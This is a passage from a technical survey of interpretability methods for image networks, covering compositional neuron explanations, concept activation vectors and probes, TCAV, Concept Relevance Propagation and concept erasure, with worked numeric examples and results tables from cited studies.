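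The limits are easy to compute for pixels that have only one label, but harder for pixels with several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". On Broden, where such overlaps are common, La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal formulas with those from beam search.

| Network | Units for which beam search missed the optimal formula | Of these, cases with equal IoU | Average IoU in these units, beam search → optimal |
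|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 → 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 → 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 → 0.041 |

The misses were frequent in two of the networks, but they lowered the scores only slightly. The larger benefit of the new algorithm is that it rules out the search as the cause of a low score. If the best formula of three concepts has an IoU of 0.04, the mismatch must come from the limit of three concepts, the concepts and their masks, or the unit itself.

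Two formulas with equal IoU can suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. No picture in the data set shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that exception. The optimal formula was "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where the data set has pictures to test it.

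On Broden, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. A beam search that used the same kind of limits but didn't guarantee an optimal result took two minutes.

### Concepts that nobody has outlined

A formula can contain only concepts that have masks. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user supply any list of concepts. A segmentation model then creates the masks by assigning each pixel the concept from the list that fits it best, and the search for formulas proceeds as before. The user can supply separate lists for objects, parts and colours, so that each pixel gets one label from each list.

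On a data set that already had human masks, the generated masks did about as well. The average IoU in the highest activation range was 0.079 with the generated masks and 0.070 with the human masks. But the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others came from errors in the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

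The method is more useful where suitable masks do not exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network trained to recognise the bird species in CUB. When they tested it with annotated photographs of everyday scenes, one of the best matches in the highest range was "pool table". 100 participants rated the relevance of formulas based on generated masks for bird species, parts and colours at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for formulas based on the everyday scenes.

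Users can also correct a list of concepts after seeing the results, but they have to notice that a concept is missing. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but its formula contained terms like "trade name" and "brand". Adding the missing concepts produced a formula with a higher IoU. Adding an unsuitable concept does little harm, because the search leaves it out if it doesn't improve the score.

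### Concept Induction

Concept Induction needs no masks. It starts with two groups of pictures, those that activate a unit strongly and those that activate it weakly, and searches for a logical description that fits the first group and excludes the second. The description can use a background hierarchy of classes. If a unit responds to pictures of sparrows, gulls and owls, and the hierarchy places all three under "bird", the program can return one general condition instead of a list:

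```
Image ⊓ ∃contains.Bird
```

Here ⊓ means "and", and the second part means "contains at least one bird". Logicians call this a class expression.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, used the method to study what information networks use from the background of a picture. Earlier work had found that some crop and weed classifiers do better than chance on small patches from the corners or centre of a photograph, most of which show little or none of the plant. On one two-class data set, accuracy on such patches was 91%. Dalal and colleagues wanted to know which visual properties of the patches activate the units.

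Dalal and colleagues used five data sets, four CNN designs, three depths in each network and five patch positions. For each patch, a program measured properties such as edges and texture, and sorted every measurement into an interval. Each interval became a class in the background hierarchy, grouped under its property. They averaged each unit's activation map to get one activation per patch. In each layer, they selected 50 units whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence.

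Patches with at least 80% of a unit's maximum activation were the positive examples, and patches with non-zero activations up to 20% of the maximum were the negative examples. The search for an expression could take up to 60 seconds. Dalal and colleagues then tested the best expression on the 30% of patches they had set aside. An expression passed if activations were significantly higher on patches that fitted it than on the others, and the difference was at least medium in size.

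Of 105,000 combinations of a unit and a family of properties, 48,013 produced a testable expression, and 13,164 of these passed. That is 27.4% of the tested expressions and 12.5% of all combinations. This is clearly more than chance would produce, since about 2,400 expressions would pass at a 5% significance level if no unit were related to its expression.

The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in deeper layers and 12.0% in the deepest. Part of this fall may come from the choice of properties, because Dalal and colleagues tested the properties with the highest rates, edges and one kind of texture measurement, only in the middle layers. But the pass rate for another kind of texture measurement, tested at all three depths, also fell from 55.2% to 33.6%. This fits the general tendency for early layers to respond to simple patterns and later ones to objects.

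Networks that relied more on the background did not have more units with a successful expression. The pass rate was highest for sugarcane, where reliance on the background was moderate, and lowest for cassava, where it was high. Dalal and colleagues note that their results are associations and do not establish what influences the classification.

The expressions are also hard to read. A condition such as "the second Gabor filter value lies between 0.105 and 0.150" is exact, but few people could recognise it in a picture. The method can return readable words only if the background knowledge contains them, as it did in the earlier studies, which used object labels.

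### Checking a unit's label with generated pictures

Different methods optimise different scores, which makes their labels hard to compare. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common test. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the label, and the test checks whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to ordinary control pictures. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control picture, so a useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

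They first tried this on units in the output layer, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels scored at least 0.98 on average in four networks, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on 50 units near the end of a ResNet50:

| Method | How it chooses a label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | the label whose pictures the unit best separates from others | 0.96 |
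| CLIP-Dissect | the words that CLIP finds closest to the pictures that activate the unit | 0.95 |
| MILAN | a description written by an image-to-text model | 0.44 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it already chooses labels by AUC. MILAN may have a disadvantage because it produces phrases like "white areas" that are hard to turn into a typical picture. Labels tended to be worse in earlier layers for all the methods Kopf and colleagues tested.

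A high score shows that the label describes something that activates the unit, but other things may activate it too. For example, the label "cat face" could score very well for a unit that also responds to cars, as long as few of the control pictures contain cars.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

The main objection to describing a network unit by unit is that many units may each respond to unrelated things, which would make their activations ambiguous. A concept may also be spread over several units. Some researchers therefore look for directions across many units instead.

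However, a layer's units match more concepts than random mixtures of those units do. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them, chosen so that the next layer could undo the change exactly. The layer therefore kept all its information, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. If concepts were equally easy to find in any mixture, this number should have stayed about the same.

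Units are also easy to experiment on, because a researcher can switch one off by setting its output to zero. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did this to a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. This helps to explain an earlier finding that units selective for one class seem unimportant, since their effect almost disappears when accuracy is averaged over hundreds of classes.

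Small groups of units can have larger effects. In the VGG-16 with the airplane unit, the four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues measured how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off those four out of 512 units reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. When they switched off the other 492 units instead, accuracy was still 77.7%.

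So intervening on a unit can be useful even if its name covers only part of what it responds to. But switching the unit off removes all of its responses. If the bed unit also responds to sofas, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from removing its response to beds.

### Formulas without positions

AND, OR and NOT combine concepts without describing how they are arranged. In formulas over masks, AND means that the same pixel has both labels, so "nose AND mouth" covers nothing even in a picture that contains both. The formula "eye OR nose OR mouth" covers the same parts of a Picasso face whether they are in their normal places or shuffled, so no formula built from these three concepts can express that a unit responds only to the normal arrangement. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for future work, and a 2022 extension of their method added relative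 position. Class expressions can contain relations, but the relations in the agricultural study connect a patch only to its own measurements, not one part of a picture to another.

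## Finding a concept as a direction in a layer's activations

Several units together can represent a concept that none of them represents alone. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and brick walls, and another to brick walls and tiles. A high activation in the first and a low one in the second then indicate stripes. A linear classifier can find such combinations from labelled examples by giving each unit a positive or negative weight.

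### One classifier, two uses

The researcher runs the network on pictures with and without the concept and records one layer's activations, a. A program then looks for weights w and a constant b that make the score w·a + b positive for pictures with the concept and negative for pictures without it.

```
score = w · a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b
predict "present" if score > 0
```

Here is an invented example with two units, w = (3, −1) and b = −8.

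| Pictures | Activations | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Striped, for training | (4, 1), (5, 3), (6, 2) | 3, 4, 8 |
| Plain, for training | (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3) | −7, −6, −2 |
| Striped, new | (5, 1), (3, 0) | 6, 1 |
| Plain, new | (4, 5), (4, 2) | −1, 2 |

The rule classifies all six training pictures and three of the four new ones correctly. In probing, the 75% accuracy on new pictures is the evidence that the layer contains information about stripes. Concept activation methods instead use the rule's weights, (3, −1), as the concept vector. This vector is perpendicular to the line where the score is zero and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

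A probe can only be judged on pictures it wasn't trained on. A late layer of a ResNet-50 outputs about 100,000 numbers per picture, and a linear classifier has a weight for each. With that many weights, it can separate a hundred pictures in almost any way, even when the labels are random. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 Broden objects on such a layer, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. All 148 classified their training pictures perfectly, but their average accuracy on new pictures was 81%.

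### Three ways to compute the vector

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. In the example above, it would return the direction (2, −1), which depends only on the three training pictures nearest the boundary. Moving the striped picture at (6, 2) further away to (12, 2) would not change the direction.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Every picture has some influence, but those near the boundary or on the wrong side have the most. If a boundary separates the groups perfectly, larger weights always make the predictions more confident, so the weights grow without limit unless the researcher adds a penalty for large weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore keep only the direction. With ordinary gradient descent, this direction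 approaches the SVM's, but other training algorithms can produce a different one.

The third method subtracts the average activations of the negative pictures from those of the positive ones. In the example, the positive average is (5, 2) and the negative average is (2, 3), so the difference is (3, −1). *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) calls this a pattern-based vector and argues that it represents the concept better than a classifier's weights do.

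A two-unit example shows how a classifier's weights can differ from a concept's direction. Suppose stripes raise the first unit's activation by 1 and leave the second unchanged, while brightness raises both by the same amount. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness and perfectly separates images with stripes from those without, so a good classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1). But stripes change only the first unit, so their true direction is (1, 0). The difference between the two groups' mean activations recovers this direction if the groups are equally bright on average.

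Pahde and colleagues tested this with concepts they could add or remove, such as timestamps on photographs of skin. The change in activations between the two versions of a picture gave them the true direction. They compared this direction with the pattern-based and SVM vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, on three data sets, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction, but the SVM vectors separated the pictures better. An SVM is therefore a reasonable choice for checking whether information is present, while a difference of means is reasonable for experiments that move activations along the vector.

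The advantage depends on the condition about brightness. A timestamp doesn't come with any particular scenery, but a photograph of a car usually also shows a road. If 99 of 100 positive pictures contain a road, the difference of means also includes most of the road's effect, and the one picture without a road hardly changes it.

### Net2Vec and concept masks

A vector for whole pictures can show that there is a nose but not where it is. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead apply one set of weights separately at every position of a layer's maps:

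```
M[i, j] = σ( Σ wₖ · [Aₖ[i, j] > Tₖ] )
```

Aₖ[i, j] is the activation of unit k at position [i, j]. The inner bracket is 1 if this activation exceeds the unit's threshold Tₖ, which is set as in Network Dissection, and 0 otherwise. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the positions above 0.5 form the concept mask. Later versions often leave out the thresholds and use the activations directly. With the weights from the first example, three neighbouring positions with activations (1, 2), (5, 1) and (6, 4) would score −7, 6 and 6, so the mask would cover the second and third.

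Training compares these masks with human-made ones. Most concepts cover a small part of the picture, so the training loss gives more weight to positions where the concept appears. Otherwise, a classifier for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels could be 98% accurate by never predicting it.

On average, combinations of units outlined concepts better than the best single unit did, and up to four times better for some colours. Fong and Vedaldi also tried using only the units with the largest weights in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet. The outlines matched human masks best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares its method with the 16-unit version, the full vector and single units.

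Masks enlarged to the size of the picture look more exact than they are. In VGG-16 the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions for a picture 224 pixels wide, so an eye 10 pixels wide may fall within a single position. The receptive fields are also much wider than the 16 pixels between positions, so a position beside the nose receives information from the nose and can score above the threshold, which makes the mask too large or shifts it. Earlier layers have narrower receptive fields, but these may cover too little of the picture for the classifier to recognise the concept. Schwalbe describes one remedy, which is to give the classifier a small window of neighbouring positions instead of one.

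Training a classifier for the same concept twice can also give different vectors, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. A researcher can average the vectors from several runs, but should first scale each one to length 1. Multiplying a run's w and b by ten changes none of its predictions, but makes that run count ten times as much in a plain average. The researcher must also divide b by the original length of w, or the boundary moves.

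A concept vector can also be made by averaging vectors trained on single pictures. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, trained one vector per picture to separate the object from its background, then averaged them. In late layers, the averaged vectors reached an IoU of 0.48, against 0.45 for vectors trained on all pictures together. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 across concepts and networks.

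### Choosing the layer, the negatives and the number of examples

Objects are usually easiest to find in late layers. In the same experiments, the average IoU of ordinary Net2Vec vectors rose from 0.23 in early layers to 0.38 in middle layers and 0.45 in late layers. Colours and textures are often easier to find in earlier layers.

Vectors for the same concept in two layers may not mean the same thing. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) added a concept's vector to the activations of one layer, ran the network up to a later layer, and compared the result with adding the later layer's own vector there. The results can match for every input only if the computation between the layers has a very special form. For example, suppose that computation replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation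 of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no fixed vector in the later layer can reproduce both changes.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors for "striped" in two neighbouring layers of a ResNet-50 did not match, though they were closer than random vectors. Even a vector they optimised to match did not match exactly. Although probes for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer they tested, the measured influence of stripes on labels such as "tiger" differed greatly between layers. They recommend computing vectors in several layers.

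The choice of negative examples can matter as much as the choice of positive ones. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the vector can depend strongly on the negatives, although researchers often choose them rather arbitrarily. They usually use random pictures, while *ConEx* (2026) uses examples of other concepts.

Nicolson and colleagues give a medical example. They looked for signs such as regular and irregular blood vessels in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random pictures as negatives, the probes were only 50–65% accurate. With pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite signs became similar. The vector for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues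 suspect the shared negatives, which the difference of means illustrates:

```
regular vector   = average(regular)   − average(absent)
irregular vector = average(irregular) − average(absent)
```

Both vectors contain the same second term, and both can partly represent "has visible vessels". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors for the medical signs was good enough to interpret, even though the second set was more accurate.

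More examples make the vector more stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so four times as many roughly halve the typical deviation. But if all the striped examples are zebras in grass, adding more such pictures will only give a more precise vector for "zebra in grass".

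The method of computing the vector also affects how much extra data helps. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training sets from 10 to 250 examples. Logistic regression kept improving, while the difference of means did well with few examples but gained no accuracy from more. A classifier can learn from varied examples that roads are an unreliable sign of cars, whereas an average changes only as much as the share of pictures with roads does.

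### Entanglement and spatial dependence

A vector is entangled if it responds to another concept as well as the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues made a data set of simple coloured shapes, called Elements, and trained networks on three versions of it. In the first version, colours and shapes occurred in all combinations, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two vectors were slightly similar. In the third, every triangle was red and nothing else was, and the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

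The second version shows how this can mislead. Red was irrelevant to the label "striped triangle", and the network correctly classified every striped triangle in the test set, including those that weren't red. A standard measure of influence still indicated that red counted in favour of the label, because the vector for red partly pointed towards triangles.

Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red" and "blue", often had negative similarity, so moving towards red also meant moving away from blue. This makes sense for a single object, which can have only one colour, but a picture can contain both a red object and a blue one.

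Nicolson and colleagues describe a third problem, spatial dependence. A vector computed from a layer's full maps has a separate weight for each unit at each position. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the weights will be large on the left and near zero on the right, so the vector represents "striped on the left". Plotting the size of the weights at each position reveals this dependence.

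In the melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" had its largest weights at the top of the picture. Flipping the examples at random made the probe more accurate, but the weights stayed uneven, so the network itself may represent borders differently at the top and bottom. Researchers can avoid position-dependent weights by averaging each unit's map first, or use them by computing separate vectors for "left" and "right". Such a vector still ties a concept to a fixed area of the picture, so it cannot represent that stripes are to the left of a triangle regardless of where the two are.

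### Control tasks

A probe can score well because it has memorised its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies this problem in language models, where researchers probe each word's activations to see whether they contain its part of speech. The paper's control task replaces the real labels with random ones but gives every occurrence of a word the same label, so "cat" might always get label 7 and "run" label 2. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well on them only by memorising each word's label.

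```
selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task
```

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one scores 90% on the control task and the other 70%. The second has a selectivity of 25 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with more layers and similar accuracy.

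This supports the use of simple probes. Schwalbe and colleagues make a related point about images. A person can find the concept in the pixels, so a sufficiently powerful probe could find it in a layer that only copied them. If a linear probe can find the concept, the network must already have done most of the processing needed to extract it from the pixels.

However, control tasks do not detect misleading correlations. A probe that recognises cars from the roads around them has not memorised anything, so it could still have high selectivity. The method also requires inputs that recur, like words, because memorising random labels for individual photographs would not help with new photographs.

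### False-positive concept vectors

To find out how much probes rely on correlated features, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained some without a single example of the concept:

1. Train an ordinary probe, for example for "horse", on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as horses.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from the 50 original negatives, with the mistakes labelled "horse".
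4. Test both probes on 100 new pictures with horses and 100 without.

The second set of probes was 74% accurate on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones. A researcher who saw only the 74% might well conclude that the vector represented horses. The vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

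Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. They generated pictures that strongly matched the vector for "car", and these seemed to show roads and vegetation. Both were much less prominent after they removed the component that the "car" vector shared with the false-positive vector.

The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence than the 74%, because the second probe's training pictures were selected using the first probe. Even if that selection had been based on meaningless noise, the second probe would tend to find a similar direction. Some of the misclassified pictures may also contain real features of the concept. For example, a cow mistaken for a horse has similar legs. The experiment shows that a probe's accuracy cannot establish what its vector represents, but it doesn't measure exactly how much of the vector is wrong.

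They then checked the vectors in other ways. One check replaces the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones and measures accuracy again. Another adds up the positive contributions to the score and computes the share from inside the object's mask. The table compares three kinds of vector, first with separate weights for each position and then with the same weights at every position.

| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share inside the mask |
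|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Trained on masks | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Difference of means, same weights everywhere | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| Trained on masks, same weights everywhere | 73% | 61% | 23% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so most vectors lost nearly all their advantage over guessing when the background changed. The vectors trained on masks lost the least, although their accuracy before the change was the lowest. Using the same weights everywhere improved almost every result.

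Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reported these results only for ordinary vectors, so we don't know how well the same measures would expose the false-positive ones. The low shares inside the masks also need some caution, because in a late layer the positions around an object receive information from it. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds creates unnatural pictures, which could reduce accuracy even for a good vector.

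Another check measures how little a vector's score changes, relative to the total change in activations, when a picture is flipped, turned grey, made noisy or given a new background. Every kind of vector got at least 0.9 out of 1 on this check. High results are to be expected, because in a space with so many dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to any given change.

### Which backgrounds cause errors

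Schwalbe and colleagues compared pasted backgrounds with each other, which avoided part of the problem with pasted pictures. They tested Net2Vec vectors for 70 object classes in seven networks. The table gives the change in IoU on four kinds of background, relative to the average over all kinds.

| Concept | Indoors | Machine rooms | Fields | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −20% | −27% | +11% | 0% |
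| Cat | +8% | 0% | −2% | +2% |
| Horse | −13% | −15% | +8% | 0% |
| Train | −23% | −33% | +15% | −5% |

Machine rooms were difficult for most concepts, perhaps because they contain so much detail. Other differences reflect where objects usually appear. For example, the cat concept did better indoors, and the horse concept did better in fields.

Schwalbe and colleagues are most concerned about animals on roads, since a car's vision system must not miss them, but they measured only a small effect there. For red foxes, the IoU fell by 1% or 2% on roads, depending on how they computed the vector, compared with about 15% in machine rooms. For wild boar on roads, it did not fall.

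They also trained vectors on objects with random backgrounds. These vectors did better than the earlier ones on new backgrounds and about as well on the original pictures. One altered copy of each training picture was enough. This training also helps locate the cause of a bias. If random backgrounds remove the bias, it came from the examples, but if it remains, the network's own activations may depend on the background.

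### SuperActivators

Scores for an object's concept are often low even within the object. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this in transformers, which divide their inputs into tokens (patches of a picture or pieces of words). They scored each token by the product of its vector with the concept vector, then compared tokens belonging to the concept with tokens from pictures or texts that did not contain it.

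Scores for tokens inside and outside a concept overlapped heavily. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside it scored higher than 98% of those outside. But most pictures that contained the concept had at least one token that scored this high. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators.

They explain them by attention, the operation through which each token collects information from the others. Some groups of attention weights, called heads, respond to a concept and also write it back into the tokens. In a simplified model, such a head changes the score sᵢ of token i as follows:

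```
new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ Σ αᵢⱼ sⱼ
αᵢⱼ = exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γ sᵢ sₖ)
```

The attention weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token, and λ and γ are positive constants. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so its score rises more. For example, suppose one token has a score of 2, another has 1 and eight have 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. After one step, these scores become 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.39, while the gap between the second token and the other eight grows only from 1 to 1.27. Over several layers, the scores of a few tokens rise further above the rest, while most tokens inside the concept stay close to the background. With enough repetitions, attention would concentrate on the extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores would disappear, but real networks have too few layers for this to happen.

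This suggests a simple detector that predicts the concept if any token scores above a threshold. Goldberg and colleagues compared it with averaging all tokens, using the network's summary token, and asking the model directly. The table gives F1 scores for a Llama model that accepts pictures and text. F1 combines the rates of missed concepts and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

| Pictures | Average | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
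|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

On three collections of texts, using the highest token beat the best alternative by 0.09 to 0.12. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of tokens inside the concept exceeded. A lower threshold includes more of the concept but also more of the background. If 2% of background tokens exceed the threshold, a picture with 500 tokens and no dog will have about ten tokens wrongly marked as dog. The choice of threshold made little difference for features from sparse autoencoders, probably because their training already keeps most values at zero.

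SuperActivators can also improve heatmaps. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the vectors of these highest tokens within a picture, then found which areas contributed to a match with this average instead of with the general concept vector. On COCO, the resulting heatmaps agreed with human masks at least as well as those made with the general vector, for all nine heatmap methods they tried.

For spatial relations, a few reliable tokens may be enough to locate a small part such as a nose. They work less well for a long object such as a train, because they may all lie at one end and give a misleading position for the whole.

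## Testing whether the classifier uses a concept

Huang and Chang's counting network showed that a probe can find information in a layer even when that information does not affect the answer. To learn whether a classifier uses a concept, researchers have to examine what the later layers do with it.

### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tests this with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which estimates how a label's score would change if a picture's activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. Let a be the activations of picture x in the chosen layer, h(a) the label's score that the later layers compute from a, and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1.

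```
S(x) = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε  as ε goes to 0
     = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = share of the class's pictures with S(x) > 0
```

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The directional derivative S(x) is positive if slightly more of the concept would raise the score. Here is an invented example with two units, five zebra pictures and the vector (0.8, −0.6) for stripes.

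| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 |
| 5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The gradients differ between pictures because the later layers are not linear. In the last layer before the class scores, each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so every picture has the same gradient and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

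Even two random groups of pictures produce a vector, and a meaningless vector can get a high TCAV score by chance. The vector is therefore trained many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as negatives. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value for a direction with no consistent effect. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" was the most important concept in all the layers that passed.

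The t-test cannot detect a faulty set of examples, such as one in which every striped object is a zebra in grass. With so many runs, even an average of 0.53 can be statistically significant.

A TCAV score also does not measure the size of an effect. If every derivative in the table were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8. That score does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision, or that 80% of zebras would get another label without their stripes.

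To compare TCAV with a known answer, the paper trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in them, varying the share of wrong captions between networks. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than the caption. For cucumbers, which one a network relied on more depended on how reliable its training captions had been. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of two of these networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

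TCAV can also help explain errors. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often graded level 1 patients as level 2. For level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The doctor who saw this wanted to make the network give these aneurysms less weight for level 1.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

TCAV estimates what a little more of a concept would do, even in pictures that do not contain it. A different approach is to take the score a picture actually received and divide it among the concepts. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, do this for single filters. They build on a heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the label's score and passes it backward through the network. Each unit j divides the relevance it has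 received, Rⱼ, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

```
zᵢⱼ = aᵢ wᵢⱼ                  contribution of input i to unit j
zⱼ  = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ                  sum of all contributions to unit j
relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ
```

An input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all units. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) adds a step at a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero before continuing backward. The resulting heatmap shows only the relevance that passed through the remaining filter.

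Suppose a network gives the label "dog" a score of 10. A fur filter has activation 2 and weight 3, so its relevance is 6. An eye filter has activation 1 and weight 4, so its relevance is 4. The left half of the picture contributes 1.5 to the fur filter's activation, and the right half contributes 0.5. For the eye filter, the left half contributes 0.25 and the right half 0.75.

| Relevance | Left half | Right half | Total |
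|---|---|---|---|
| Through the fur filter | 1.5/2 × 6 = 4.5 | 0.5/2 × 6 = 1.5 | 6 |
| Through the eye filter | 0.25/1 × 4 = 1 | 0.75/1 × 4 = 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The ordinary heatmap colours both halves about equally. CRP shows that the left half matters mainly for its fur and the right half mainly for its eye, and that fur contributes more to the score overall.

Filters with similar activations can contribute very differently to a classifier's output. Achtibat and colleagues found several filters in a VGG-16 that responded to buttons, whether on a laptop or a remote control. For the label "remote control", the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were roughly reversed. These filters would have seemed to be near duplicates in a description based only on activations.

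They also tested whether CRP helps people. They gave two classifiers pictures with a thick black border, which only one of the classifiers had learned to use. With CRP explanations, participants recognised the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 73% of the others. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 75% and 53%. Each method had only 25 participants, and participants rated the CRP explanations as the least clear.

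Chormai and colleagues extend this calculation from filters to directions. For a direction u of length 1, the relevance is

```
relevance = (u · a) (u · c)
```

where c measures how the score responds to each activation. In the simplest version, c is the gradient, so the second factor is the same S that TCAV uses. The first factor is the amount of the concept in the picture. If picture 1 in the zebra example has activations (5, 0), it contains 4 units of stripes, and their relevance is 4 × 1.0 = 4. A picture with the same gradient but no stripes would have a relevance of 0, although TCAV would still count it as positive.

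Relevance divides up a score, and other backward rules divide it differently. It doesn't show what the network would do without the concept. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on a picture of a safe with a watermark that contributed to the label "safe". They set the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and concluded that these had helped but were not decisive. One of the filters also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, and to a puma's whiskers, so removing it permanently could make the network worse at recognizing pumas.

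### Erasing a concept

If a concept is a direction instead of a filter, a researcher can subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

```
a′ = a − (a · v) v
```

The later layers then run on a′ instead of a. For picture 1, a · v is 4, so a′ = (5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.8, 2.4). If the later layers compute the zebra score as 2a₁ + a₂, the score falls from 10 to 6. Researchers can also cover the concept in the picture itself, mainly to check learned rules.

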